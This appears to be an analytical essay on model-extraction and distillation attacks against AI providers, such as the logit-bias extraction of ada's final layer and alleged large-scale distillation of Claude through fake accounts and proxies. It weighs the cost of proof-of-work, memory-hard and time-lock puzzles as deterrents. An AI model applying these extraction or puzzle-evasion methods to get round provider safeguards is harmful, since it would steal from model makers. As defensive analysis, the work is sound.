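OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let users add a bias to the scores of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues added a large bias to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five alongside a reference token, and measured their scores relative to that token's. They repeated this across the whole vocabulary to recover each full list of scores. Extracting the ada matrix took fewer than 20 million queries and cost $4, and the babbage matrix cost $12. For two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, they spent $200 and $800 to find *h*, and estimated that extracting the full matrices, which they did not do, would cost $2,000 and $8,000.

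A puzzle costing the attacker one cent per query would have raised the cost of the $4 attack on ada by up to $200,000. OpenAI and Google took the simpler step of changing their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues told them of the attack. The changes their paper suggests include removing the bias option and refusing queries that combine it with log-probabilities, which made the attack ten times cheaper.

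The stolen layer also had little value. It shows how wide a model is, which hints at its total size, but Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the next layer and no immediate practical use for the one they had. The main lesson is that *p* can be very low, because a provider that charges by the token may sell very short answers for a tiny fraction of a cent, and some attacks need nothing longer.

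### One ability or many

A few thousand answers can be enough to copy one ability of a language model. AsiaOne describes a November 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They translated the answers with a cheaper OpenAI model, assembled 10,750 bilingual examples, and used these to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. The set could be this small partly because Qwen2.5-72B was already a capable model.

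A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to reuse the result of one expensive query. A team can store the answer and train several models on it, so it pays for the query and solves the puzzle only once.

The table shows what each cent of puzzle cost would add to the bill for attacks of different sizes.

| Goal | Answers needed (*N*) | Added by each cent of puzzle cost |
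|---|---|---|
| House-number classifier, with all the pictures but few labels | 250 | $2.50 |
| One ability of a language model (AsiaOne) | about 5,000 | $50 |
| CIFAR10 classifier, with synthetic inputs only (Shafran and colleagues) | 20 million | $200,000 |
| Last layer of ada (Carlini and colleagues) | under 20 million | under $200,000 |
| Programming, tool use and related skills, two companies together (Anthropic) | 16.4 million | $164,000 |

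The last row shows what Anthropic accuses two companies of collecting. Nobody outside those companies knows how many of the answers they needed. A careful attacker might have managed with far fewer, and *N* should be the smallest number that is enough.

### The campaigns of 2026

Among the three laboratories it accused in February 2026, Anthropic attributed 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. It bases these attributions on network addresses, on request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and on the timing of MiniMax's product plans.

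Anthropic later alleged larger campaigns. In a June 10 letter to two US senators, it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating more than 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5 through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). By September, the company put Alibaba's total for May to July at over 151 million exchanges, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists proxy networks, fake accounts and exchanges harvested from users among the methods.

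In a September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI described distillation as the "critical core" of AI development at DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They believe the Chinese government probably knew of it. The agencies say the companies reach American models through the makers' own interfaces, cloud platforms, services that bundle many models, and unauthorised resellers. The companies also save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. Providers respond with measures such as bans and identity checks.

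The advisory gives outsiders little to check, and some of its dates are hard to reconcile with when the models were released. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025", but they came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek had released R1, one of the two models it supposedly trained on this material, in January 2025. The dates may simply be careless, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory's details. The agencies also write that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. When US officials made a similar charge in July, researchers pointed to a lack of evidence and some praised the model's technical innovations, according to Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

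Chinese officials reject the accusations. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, reports that foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress in AI to "technological self-reliance" and that the ministry urged the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears". DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press. The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. In earlier private talks, in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting where it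 amounted to theft of intellectual property, a US official told Reuters. They made no concrete commitments.

*V* depends partly on how much the copied answers helped. A US official told Reuters that Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

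Lambert is closer to the second view. He thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect on its next model and were probably the work of a small team. He thinks the quantities for MiniMax and Moonshot could meaningfully improve a model, but doubts they were crucial. Outputs from a stronger teacher sometimes make a student worse, for reasons researchers don't fully understand, so using them well is itself a research problem. The best models also depend increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task. Most of the computation in this training goes into generating those attempts, which another model's answers cannot replace.

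Lambert also writes that a laboratory without a full training process for some ability can gain a massive boost by distilling that ability from the leading model. This is compatible with his doubts about the total effect, because a copy may be worth a lot for adding one missing skill but much less for building a whole competing model.

### Pricing sixteen million answers

The Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns, for example, together involved *N* = 16.4 million exchanges. Lambert assumes that each contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, for a total of roughly 150 to 400 billion. For comparison, he says that Olmo 3's makers used 20 billion tokens for one stage of its training and could reasonably have used ten times as many.

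Anthropic does not state which Claude models the two companies used most or what they paid, so these estimates use the list price of Claude Opus 4.5, which it released in November 2025. That price was $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. The whole campaign would have cost about $820,000 if every exchange was short and almost entirely input, and about $10 million if every exchange was long and almost entirely output. A middle case of 17,500 tokens per exchange, at an average of $15 per million, comes to 26 cents an exchange and $4.3 million in total. Shared subscriptions may have made the real bill much smaller.

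DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million is only a little higher than the middle estimate of $4.3 million for buying answers. This doesn't show that buying answers is a poor bargain, because the $5.6 million covers the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 and leaves out the earlier research and experiments. The NSA, CISA and FBI call the figure misleading because it omits the true cost of data that they believe DeepSeek took from American models. Independently reaching the abilities of a leading model in 2026 surely costs much more, though no laboratory has published a figure that would establish *V*.

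With the middle price and no fixed costs, the threshold formula gives the following results.

| Most the attacker would pay (*M*) | Puzzle cost per answer that deters him (*w*\*) | Compared with the 26-cent price |
|---|---|---|
| $5.6 million | 8 cents | 0.3 times |
| $20 million | 96 cents | 3.6 times |
| $100 million | $5.84 | 22 times |

Each million dollars of fixed costs lowers these thresholds by about 6 cents. An attacker who pays less than list price can spend what he saves, at most 26 cents, on harder puzzles.

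No company publishes a budget for distillation, so the evidence on which *B* is realistic for a large laboratory is indirect. At 26 cents each, the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba would have cost about $40 million. If Alibaba collected them and paid anything close to that, it could afford the running example nine times over. Even an open research project can have large resources. Lambert recalls that Olmo 3's makers used millions of GPU-hours of donated or public computing to generate synthetic data. At $2 an hour, the rental price DeepSeek assumed for its own calculation, each million hours is worth $2 million. The first row therefore describes a small company better than a leading laboratory. For a leading laboratory, a puzzle would probably have to cost dollars per answer.

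Even a puzzle hard enough to deter the $100 million attacker from collecting 16.4 million answers would not prevent someone from copying just one ability. The 5,000 answers in the Shanghai project would cost about $1,300 at 26 cents each, and the puzzle would add only $29,000. A university group might find that expensive, but a company would hardly notice it.

### How long an attacker can wait

A copied ability seems to stay useful for a matter of months. Early in 2026, Lambert considered Claude unusually valuable as a teacher of agentic work, but he expected this advantage to shrink over the next few months as other models caught up. In mathematics, plenty of models were already good enough to learn from. So *V* falls as *L* runs out, because each new competitor gives the attacker another source for the same ability.

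MiniMax quickly moved part of its traffic to Anthropic's new model, which also suggests that answers from the older one had become less attractive. They still had some value, since more than half of the traffic stayed on the older model.

The collection rates that Anthropic reports are fast compared with a useful life of, say, 90 days. The 28.8 million exchanges of April to June average 640,000 a day, and at that rate the attacker would collect 16.4 million in 26 days. At the later peak of nearly 3 million a day, he would need less than six days. To make him fail the patience test, puzzles would have to slow him down by a factor of 3.5 at the first rate and about 16 at the second, and keep doing so when he adds more machines and accounts.

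## What a puzzle costs on the attacker's hardware

In the example of the 16.4 million answers, an attacker willing to pay $5.6 million gives up when each puzzle costs him about 8 cents, and one willing to pay $100 million gives up at $5.84. Published tests of proof of work report seconds, not cents. To convert them, let *r* be the number of hashes the attacker's machine computes per second and *R* the hourly cost of running it. A puzzle of difficulty *k* then costs him, on average,

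*w* = *R* × 2^*k* / (3,600 × *r*)

The provider chooses *k*, but the attacker chooses the machine, and with it both *R* and *r*.

### From seconds to dollars

With puzzles, the Knockoff attack that Dziedzic and colleagues ran on their CIFAR10 model took 86,185 seconds to get 30,000 answers. That is about 24 hours on one processor core, assuming the solver used only one. Cloud companies rent processors in units called vCPUs, each a core or half a core. *AWS c8a.large Price*, an October 2026 page from the price tracker Holori, lists an Amazon machine with two vCPUs at $0.1078 an hour, or 5.4 cents per vCPU. At that price, the attack would cost $1.29 on one vCPU, or about 0.004 cents an answer.

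The attacker could pay less by using spot machines, spare capacity that Amazon rents cheaply but can take back at short notice. Interruptions hardly matter, because failed attempts bring a solver no closer to a solution, so there is no progress to lose. Holori's *c8a.large*, from February 2026, lists the same machine at $0.0358 an hour on the spot market, which brings the attack down to 43 cents. AWS's *Amazon EC2 On-Demand Pricing* lists official prices in the same range, at €0.0343 and €0.0429 per vCPU-hour for extra processor time on two types of small Linux machine.

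An attacker who owns his computer pays for electricity instead of computer rental. Fukuda measured how much electricity a whole desktop computer used while it sent 5,000 queries to a CIFAR10 model protected by proof of work, and priced it at 31 yen per kilowatt-hour.

| Who is asking | Hours | Electricity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 13.3 | 2.40 kWh | 74 yen |
| Knockoff | 83.2 | 9.36 kWh | 290 yen |
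| CopyCat | 103.9 | 11.52 kWh | 357 yen |

The 290 yen cost for Knockoff is about $2, which is roughly in line with the $4.49 it would cost to rent one vCPU for the same 83 hours.

The computer drew 60 watts even when idle, which over 83 hours accounts for more than half of Knockoff's electricity. Excluding idle consumption, the attacker used 4.4 kWh and the ordinary user 1.6 kWh. The attack took 6.2 times as long as the ordinary user's queries but used only 2.7 times as much electricity above idle. So a ratio of waiting times can overstate the ratio of costs even when everyone has the same computer.

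### How slow the 2022 solver was

The times in the 2022 paper come from a slow program. A puzzle with seven hexadecimal zeros (28 bits) takes 2^28, or about 268 million, hashes on average. Dziedzic and colleagues report times of up to 511 seconds for it, which implies about 525,000 hashes a second. That run may have been unlucky, and they report 20 seconds or more for six zeros, so the true speed may have been closer to 840,000. The calculations below use 525,000. If the true speed was twice that, solving the puzzles took twice as many hashes, and every time given below for a different machine doubles.

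Both of the following hashing speeds are low. According to the manual for Back's Hashcash tool, a 24-bit puzzle takes an average of 25 seconds on a 3 GHz Pentium 4, a desktop processor of the early 2000s, which is about 670,000 hashes a second. The security researcher Tavis Ormandy measured about 2.1 million hashes a second on the small virtual machine that Google's cloud service offers free (Ormandy, in *Anubis*).

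The programming language is probably the explanation. Dziedzic and colleagues adapted an old Python implementation of Hashcash, and Python adds a lot of overhead to a task as small as one hash. The code they describe closely resembles the module that Mertz (2004) posted to a Python mailing list in *Pure Python hashcash implementation*. That module uses the hash function SHA-1 and rounds the difficulty up to whole hexadecimal digits. Their test machine also contained four graphics cards, which a plain Python solver doesn't use.

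The paper acknowledges that users with better hardware will solve puzzles faster, but its example is a processor with a higher clock frequency, which would be perhaps two or three times faster.

### The same puzzles on faster machines

Graphics cards hash quickly because they can make thousands of attempts in parallel. Tom's Hardware's *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers* reports that the company Specops ran a password-recovery program on three chips. One of them, Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card, computed 27.7 billion SHA-256 hashes a second. It computed around 70 billion a second with SHA-1, but a new system is more likely to use SHA-256. At 27.7 billion, the card is about 53,000 times as fast as the Python solver, so a puzzle that took the solver 511 seconds would take the card about a hundredth of a second.

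Attackers can get much of this speed without a graphics card. On a Ryzen 9 7950X desktop processor, *PoW Buster*, an open-source solver for the puzzles that some websites set their visitors, computes 89 million SHA-256 hashes a second with one thread and 1.47 billion with all 32.

The table applies these speeds to two results from Dziedzic and colleagues. The Knockoff attack took 494 seconds without puzzles and 174 times as long with them. DataFree would need 2.29 × 10¹¹ seconds, the largest figure in the paper, to copy the CIFAR10 model.

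| Machine | Hashes per second | Knockoff's puzzles | Knockoff's total time, against no puzzles | DataFree's puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python solver of 2022 | 525,000 | 23.8 hours | 174 times | 7,300 years |
| Ryzen 9 7950X, one thread | 89 million | 8.4 minutes | 2.0 times | 43 years |
| Ryzen 9 7950X, 32 threads | 1.47 billion | 31 seconds | 1.06 times | 2.6 years |
| Nvidia H200 | 15.1 billion | 3.0 seconds | 1.006 times | 92 days |
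| Nvidia RTX 5090 | 27.7 billion | 1.6 seconds | 1.003 times | 50 days |

A better program on one thread of a newer processor reduces the multiple from 174 to 2. In general, if puzzles make an attack *m* times as long on the provider's test machine, they make it 1 + (*m* − 1)/*s* times as long on a machine that hashes *s* times as fast. Puzzles make a CopyCat attack about 0.2% longer on one RTX 5090, whereas Dziedzic, Kaleem and Papernot (2022) write in their blog post on the scheme that the attacker "faces a 100x increase".

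The gap is smaller in money than in time, because a graphics card costs more to rent than a core. Runpod's *Rent NVIDIA RTX 5090 GPUs from $1.39/hr* lists the card at $1.39 an hour on "Secure Cloud" and $0.69 on "Community Cloud". Solving DataFree's puzzles with the Python solver would take about 64 million core-hours, which would cost $3.4 million at Amazon's list price. Solving them on the card would cost between $830 and $1,680. The card therefore cuts the attacker's cost by a factor of 2,000 to 4,000, compared with 53,000 for time.

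These are the hardest puzzles in the paper, yet solving them on the card would cost less than the $2,400 Amazon's labelling service would charge to label all 60,000 CIFAR10 pictures. The attacker would also have to pay the provider's ordinary price for 20 million answers, which would deter him more than the 7,000 years of puzzles.

Ordinary processors can solve the puzzles about as cheaply as the card. *PoW Buster*'s public demonstration runs on an eight-vCPU server rented for €14.58 a month, and its author estimates 80 to 100 million hashes a second per thread. If the server ran at that speed all month, DataFree's puzzles would cost roughly €830 to €1,040. Most of the saving therefore comes from replacing the Python program with a faster one, which an attacker can download for free.

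### Which machines a laboratory would use

A laboratory that trains language models already has large numbers of data-centre chips, but these aren't the cheapest machines for hashing. In the Specops tests, the H200 was a little over half as fast as the gaming card, and AMD's MI300X computed 24.7 billion hashes a second. Tom's Hardware explains that hashing relies on 32-bit integer arithmetic, while AI chips devote most of their circuits to other number formats.

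Diverting AI chips to solve puzzles is also expensive. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year contract for an H100, the H200's predecessor, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. Even if an H200 cost only $2.35 an hour, each hash would cost three to six times as much as on a rented RTX 5090. A laboratory short of AI chips would do better to keep them training models and solve the puzzles on ordinary processors.

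Attackers may not always be able to rent gaming cards at the advertised price. SemiAnalysis found on-demand capacity sold out for every type of graphics chip in early 2026. Hivenet's *RTX 4090 rental vs RTX 5090* (2026) offered the RTX 5090 from €0.75 an hour in October but warned that a published price does not guarantee availability. A shortage could raise the attacker's costs several times over, but this matters little when each answer initially costs a tiny fraction of a cent.

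Chips made for Bitcoin mining are much faster than any graphics card, but they can only apply SHA-256 twice to data in Bitcoin's own format. They can't solve a SHA-1 puzzle, and a provider using SHA-256 can keep them out by choosing a different format. Changing the format doesn't keep out graphics cards, because an attacker can reprogram them.

### What a one-cent puzzle means for a laptop

At $0.69 an hour, one cent rents an RTX 5090 for 52 seconds, enough time to compute 1.4 trillion hashes. A provider that wants each puzzle to cost the attacker a cent must therefore require about 40 zero bits.

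*PoW Buster* reproduces browser tests of ordinary devices solving a puzzle from a system called Cap.js. The puzzle consists of 50 smaller ones and takes about 3.3 million hashes. A MacBook Air M3 solved it in 0.31 seconds and a Samsung Galaxy A11, a cheap phone, in 4.6 seconds. At those speeds, the one-cent puzzle would take the laptop 38 hours and the phone 23 days. An 8-cent puzzle would take the laptop almost 13 days.

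Some of this gap comes from the browser. *PoW Buster* reports that well-written native programs are more than a hundred times faster than the JavaScript that some of these systems run in the visitor's browser. It concludes that no practical difficulty can both stop automated solving and stay bearable in a browser. Customers of an AI provider who connect through their own software could also use a native solver, and then only their hardware would make them slower than the attacker.

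Anubis, a program that uses such puzzles to protect websites from AI crawlers, has met the same objection. By default it requires 16 zero bits and then admits the visitor for a week. Ormandy counted 11,508 people who had starred the project on GitHub and assumed that each star represented a protected site. Google's free machine could solve the puzzles for all of them in about six minutes, an amount of computing he calls "too cheap to even be worth billing for". In his view the puzzles hurt visitors with weak devices rather than AI companies, which have data centres full of processors.

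### Puzzles that need memory

A graphics card can run thousands of hash attempts at once because each attempt needs hardly any memory. A *memory-hard* function removes this advantage by requiring a large block of memory for every attempt. Memory takes up chip space and costs money for any buyer, so a specialised machine can't run many more attempts at once than an ordinary computer with the same amount of memory.

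There are several ways to do this. Scrypt and Argon2, which programmers mostly use to protect stored passwords, fill a block of memory with random-looking data and repeatedly read parts of it back. RandomX, which the cryptocurrency Monero uses, also makes the computer run randomly generated programs, which suits general-purpose processors. Equihash requires finding a set of inputs whose hashes cancel out when combined bit by bit. Wagner's algorithm, the best known method for finding such a set, sorts long lists that have to stay in memory.

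In *Equihash*, Biryukov and Khovratovich (2017) wanted a puzzle that would cost about as much to solve on special hardware as on a desktop computer but still be easy to check. The version they offered for immediate use needs 700 MB of memory, takes 15 seconds on a 2.1 GHz processor, and produces a 120-byte proof. According to *Equihash*, solving it with half the memory takes 1,000 times as much computation.

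That factor of 1,000 is the penalty for having too little memory. The ratio between a laptop and a specialised machine with plenty of memory is a separate figure, and it depends on assumptions that the journal's reviewers questioned. One assumption was that no chip could move more than a terabyte per second to and from memory, a limit AI chips have since far exceeded. Another was that nobody would find a faster method than Wagner's. One reviewer also pointed to a parallel attack that would cut the solving time in proportion to memory bandwidth. Biryukov and Khovratovich added a discussion of such attacks but replied that their practicality "seems to be pure speculation".

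Memory-hard puzzles also take more work to check. With ordinary Hashcash, the server computes one hash in well under a millionth of a second. If the provider replaces that hash with scrypt, the server has to fill the memory just as the solver does, and one of the reviewers considered this overhead undesirably high. The other suggested Argon2d, a faster function, and pointed out that the server still evaluates it only once, while the solver evaluates it many times. For example, if one evaluation takes a tenth of a second, a ten-second puzzle allows about 100 attempts, and checking the solution takes 1% of the user's work. A provider selling answers at 26 cents each could easily afford that, although people could waste the server's time by submitting false solutions.

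A puzzle that occupies 700 MB of memory may force a cheap phone to close other applications, or may not run on it at all. Memory-hardness mainly narrows the gap between ordinary computers and specialised chips, and a phone is still slower than a server.

Even a perfect memory-hard function, one that gave the attacker no advantage, would be cheap for him to solve. He would need as much computing time as an ordinary user, but a core-second costs only 0.0015 cents at Amazon's list price. Equihash's 15 seconds would cost 0.02 cents on one core. The provider would have to require an hour and a half of work from a core for every answer to make a puzzle cost him 8 cents, and four and a half days to make it cost $5.84.

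The same limit applies to proof of elapsed time, which Dziedzic and colleagues suggest as a way to save energy. A secure component of the processor certifies that the user has kept the processor occupied for a set period, so a faster chip doesn't shorten the wait. But the attacker can rent suitable processors from a cloud company, again for a few cents an hour. Fukuda's proposal to make users store data while they wait also adds little, since keeping a gigabyte for 100 hours costs about a tenth of a yen at the storage price in that paper.

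### The bill for sixteen million answers

If a provider had required 10 core-seconds of work for each of the 16.4 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot and MiniMax, the total would have been about 45,600 core-hours. The cost of that work depends on where the attacker does it and on the hardware and software the provider used to set the difficulty. Ten seconds is about 5 million hashes with the Python solver, but about 890 million with *PoW Buster*'s program on one thread of the Ryzen processor.

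| How the attacker solves the puzzles | Total cost | Per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rented cores as fast as the provider's, list price | $2,460 | 0.015 cents |
| The same cores at the spot price | $820 | 0.005 cents |
| RTX 5090, difficulty set with the fast program | $100 to $200 | about 0.001 cents |
| RTX 5090, difficulty set with the Python solver | $0.60 to $1.20 | less than 0.00001 cents |

In the last row, a single card solves all 16.4 million puzzles in 52 minutes. The electricity figures lead to the same conclusion. If every answer took as much electricity as Knockoff's did in Fukuda's test, the campaign would use about 31,000 kWh, which would cost about 950,000 yen (roughly $6,000).

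The answers would cost about $4.3 million at the middle estimate of 26 cents each. The puzzles would add less than 0.06% to that bill, even in the most expensive row of the table. They would have to be more than 500 times as hard to stop the attacker whose limit is $5.6 million, even if his hardware and software were no better than the provider expected.

### Computing power that somebody else pays for

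An attacker may not have to pay for the computation. Criminals control botnets, which are networks of computers infected with malicious software, and the computers' owners pay for the electricity. If 10,000 infected machines each contributed one core, they would finish the 45,600 core-hours in less than five hours.

Memory-hard puzzles offer little protection against botnets. One reviewer of *Equihash* objected that a botnet consists of the same type of hardware that honest users have, so a puzzle designed to run well on a home computer also runs well on an infected one. The reviewer added that botnets already mine Bitcoin, and that hiding the extra load is probably not difficult because most home computers are idle much of the time.

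The attacker could also pass the work to the computers of people who visit a website. A puzzle is only a short string of characters, and the server can't detect which machine found the solution. Ormandy compares Anubis with Coinhive, a service that let website owners mine cryptocurrency on their visitors' computers, and the same technique would work for puzzles that protect a model.

Stolen computing power isn't free, since whoever controls a botnet could earn money by mining cryptocurrency with it or renting it out. A large company would also have little reason to commit a crime to avoid a $2,460 bill. Stolen computing power matters more to a small attacker who couldn't otherwise afford hard puzzles. If his puzzle cost *w* falls to nearly zero, harder puzzles can deter him only by making him wait.

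## Solving many puzzles at once, on many machines and through many accounts

The time an attacker spends on puzzles depends on how many machines he uses, but the total work does not. Suppose each of *N* answers comes with a puzzle that takes one processor core *d* seconds. If the attacker divides the puzzles among *M* cores, he finishes them in

*T* = *N* × *d* / *M*

The cost stays at *N* × *w*, because a thousand cores rented for an hour cost the same as one core rented for a thousand hours. The table applies this to the running example's 16.4 million answers, at ten core-seconds each (about 45,600 core-hours in total), and compares the time taken with a useful life *L* of 90 days.

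| Cores | Time to solve all the puzzles | Compared with *L* | Cost at list price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 years | 21 times | $2,460 |
| 22 | 86 days | 0.96 times | $2,460 |
| 1,000 | 46 hours | 0.02 times | $2,460 |
| 10,000 | 4.6 hours | 0.002 times | $2,460 |

The attacker can also solve puzzles while he collects answers. If each answer required a ten-second puzzle, he would need about 75 cores to collect 640,000 answers a day, the average rate of the spring campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. He would need about 350 cores to collect 3 million a day. Each answer would arrive ten seconds later, but the campaign would end at almost the same time.

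The formula assumes that the attacker can send a query without waiting for earlier answers, which isn't always true. In one attack that Dziedzic and colleagues tested, the attacker sends 1,000 queries, trains the copy on all the answers so far, and uses it to choose the next 1,000. The attacker can solve all the puzzles in a round at once but can't start the next round until that one is finished. If each puzzle takes ten seconds and runs on its own core, nine rounds add at least 90 seconds. In a programming session with a language model, each request also depends on the last reply, so 50 requests would take at least 500 seconds longer. But an attacker who wants thousands of sessions can run them all at once.

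Each puzzle would have to take about 79 minutes of core time to keep 10,000 cores busy for 90 days. This would cost about $1.2 million, or 7 cents an answer, and that cost alone would almost deter the attacker with a limit of $5.6 million. The delay is therefore a separate obstacle only for an attacker with a fixed set of machines, not for one who can rent as many cores as he likes. The running example would take 237 days on a single eight-core computer, although someone limited to one computer could hardly pay $4.3 million for the answers. If he wanted only the 5,000 answers that can be enough for one ability, his computer would solve the puzzles in under two hours.

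### Splitting a single puzzle

An attacker with many cores can give each core its own puzzle or have several cores work on the same puzzle. Hashcash allows both. Its attempts are independent, so cores sharing a puzzle can each try different suffixes until one succeeds, and *M* cores take on average 1/*M* of the time one core would. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner call a brute-force search for an encryption key "trivially parallelizable" for the same reason in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (1996).

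Back, who invented Hashcash, classifies it as parallelizable in his 2002 paper, although Dziedzic and colleagues write in their ethics statement that it "is difficult to parallelize". The 2002 paper also lists as an open problem whether any puzzle that is as easy to check as Hashcash can resist parallel solving. In an earlier mailing-list post, *A non-parellelizable form of hashcash*, Back (2000) listed properties that a puzzle might have and credited his original scheme with three of them, which did not include resistance to parallel solving.

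The mistake matters if a provider treats a measured solving time as a minimum wait. A puzzle that takes one core ten seconds takes 32 equally fast cores about a third of a second, so the attacker who works in rounds can also avoid most of his 90-second delay.

### Puzzles that one processor must solve step by step

Some puzzles do resist splitting. Rivest and colleagues wanted to encrypt a message so that nobody could read it until a chosen amount of time had passed. They based their *time-lock puzzle* on repeated squaring:

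1. The puzzle's maker multiplies two large secret primes, *p* and *q*, and publishes the product *n*.
2. The maker also publishes a starting number *a* and a number of steps *t*.
3. The solver squares *a* and keeps the remainder after dividing by *n*, then squares that remainder, and so on, *t* times. The result is *a* raised to the power 2^*t*, modulo *n*.

For example, take *p* = 11, *q* = 23, *n* = 253 and *a* = 2. Squaring *a* ten times modulo *n* gives 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202 and 71. The solver needs each number to calculate the next, so a second computer doesn't speed this up. The maker has a shortcut, because anyone who knows *p* and *q* can divide the exponent by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) = 220 and keep only the remainder. The exponent 2^10 = 1,024 becomes 144, and 2^144 modulo 253 is also 71.

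The shortcut saves almost nothing with numbers this small. But if *n* has 2,048 bits and the solver must do a billion squarings, the maker's exponent still has at most 2,048 bits, so the maker can check the result with a few thousand multiplications. The solver could find the shortcut by factoring *n*, but for large enough primes this takes far longer than the squarings.

Rivest and colleagues say that for such a puzzle "having many computers is no better than having one", although a fast computer is still better than a slow one. In a talk transcribed in *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions* (diyhpl.us), Rivest describes a puzzle of this type that locked a time capsule in 1999. Solvers opened the capsule twenty years later.

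The maker of a time-lock puzzle needs a secret to check the solution quickly, but anyone can quickly check the output of a *verifiable delay function*. *Verifiable Delay Functions* (Boneh, Bonneau and colleagues, 2018) defines such a function by three algorithms: one sets the public parameters, one computes an output and usually a short proof, and one checks them. The computation must take *t* steps in sequence. More precisely, an adversary who has studied the parameters in advance and then receives a random input must have only a negligible chance of finding the output in significantly fewer than *t* steps, even with a very large number of processors.

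A long chain of hashes, each computed from the one before, would also make the solver work in sequence, but the checker would have to repeat the whole chain. Boneh and colleagues therefore focus on making the check fast. A provider that checks only its own customers' solutions could use time-lock puzzles and keep *p* and *q* secret.

For both kinds of puzzle, the guarantee applies to one input at a time. An attacker who wants 16.4 million answers receives 16.4 million inputs and can give each core a different one. A thousand cores working on ten-second time-lock puzzles finish a thousand every ten seconds, so all 16.4 million take 46 hours, the same as with Hashcash.

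Back made this point in 2002 about distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many computers overload a server. Dingledine, Freedman and Molnar had argued that puzzles that resist splitting would protect better against them. Back replied that the attacker could "farm out multiple challenges as easily as farm out a sub-divided single challenge", unless the server limited how many challenges it gave each recognisably unique client, and he added that one client can easily pose as many. He also objected that the sequential puzzles known at the time took far longer to check and needed a secret key that someone might steal, and he recommended Hashcash instead. Dziedzic and colleagues cite this argument, so their choice of Hashcash doesn't depend on the mistaken claim about splitting.

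Sequential puzzles can put ordinary customers at a greater disadvantage relative to the attacker. A customer waiting for one answer can use all eight cores of a laptop on a Hashcash puzzle but only one on a time-lock puzzle, while the attacker has enough puzzles to keep all his cores busy with either kind. The customer's wait is more predictable with a time-lock puzzle, though, because the number of squarings is fixed.

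### Charging time instead of work

A provider could also make users wait without giving them anything to compute. *Lazy Susan* (Crowcroft, Deegan and colleagues, 2007) proposed this for internet services. The server answers a request with a waiting time and ignores the client until that time has passed. It doesn't have to keep a record of the client, because it encrypts the time when the wait ends in a "delay cookie" that the client sends back. People with slow devices wait no longer than people with fast ones, and waiting uses hardly any electricity.

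For the same reason, the puzzle cost *w* falls to almost zero. A forced wait therefore can't raise computing costs enough to make an attack unaffordable or unprofitable, so it can deter the attacker only through delay. But Crowcroft and colleagues acknowledge that a computer can wait for many things at once. Their analysis assumes that the server allows each network address only a few open connections, perhaps one.

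With that limit, a server in their model needs only a short delay when there is one attacker for every 100 ordinary clients, even if attackers send requests 100 times as fast. Delaying everyone by a tenth of the usual interval between an ordinary client's requests lets the server handle as many ordinary clients as it could with no attackers.

When a service makes users wait for each answer, an attacker who wants millions of answers gains from extra addresses, since each one lets him wait for another answer at the same time. Crowcroft and colleagues argue that attackers have no incentive to use a botnet, because extra computers don't make a wait end sooner, but this is true only of a single request. They also recognise that computational work has an advantage over waiting, because it takes up the attacker's resources whatever identity he uses.

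Proof of elapsed time, the energy-saving alternative that Dziedzic and colleagues suggest, comes from the blockchain software Hyperledger Sawtooth, which uses it to decide who adds the next block. The participants can't rely on one another's clocks, so each uses an enclave, a protected area of an Intel processor that is meant to stop even the computer's owner from altering the program inside. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022) describe the procedure in *Multi-Certificate Attacks Against Proof-of-Elapsed-Time And Their Countermeasures*. The enclave chooses a random waiting time and starts a timer. The computer waits and then calls the enclave again, which signs a certificate if the time has passed. The participant with the shortest waiting time adds the block.

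In Sawtooth's procedure, the enclave's program doesn't run during the wait, and the processor is free to do other things, contrary to what Dziedzic and colleagues assume. A computer can also run several enclaves, according to LF Decentralized Trust's *Hyperledger Sawtooth Blockchain Security (Part One)* (2018). So a certificate shows that time has passed, but not that the wait kept a machine busy.

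Designers of such systems have to add a rule about identity. *PoQ*, which proposes a related blockchain design, relies on a policy of "one node one machine" to stop one participant from posing as several. Such rules can fail. Wang and colleagues found that an early version of Sawtooth let a dishonest participant obtain several certificates in parallel, a flaw the developers then fixed.

If a provider could limit each machine to one wait at a time, *N* answers would take *N* × *d* / *M* seconds on *M* machines. This is the same formula as for puzzles, with rented machines in place of rented cores.

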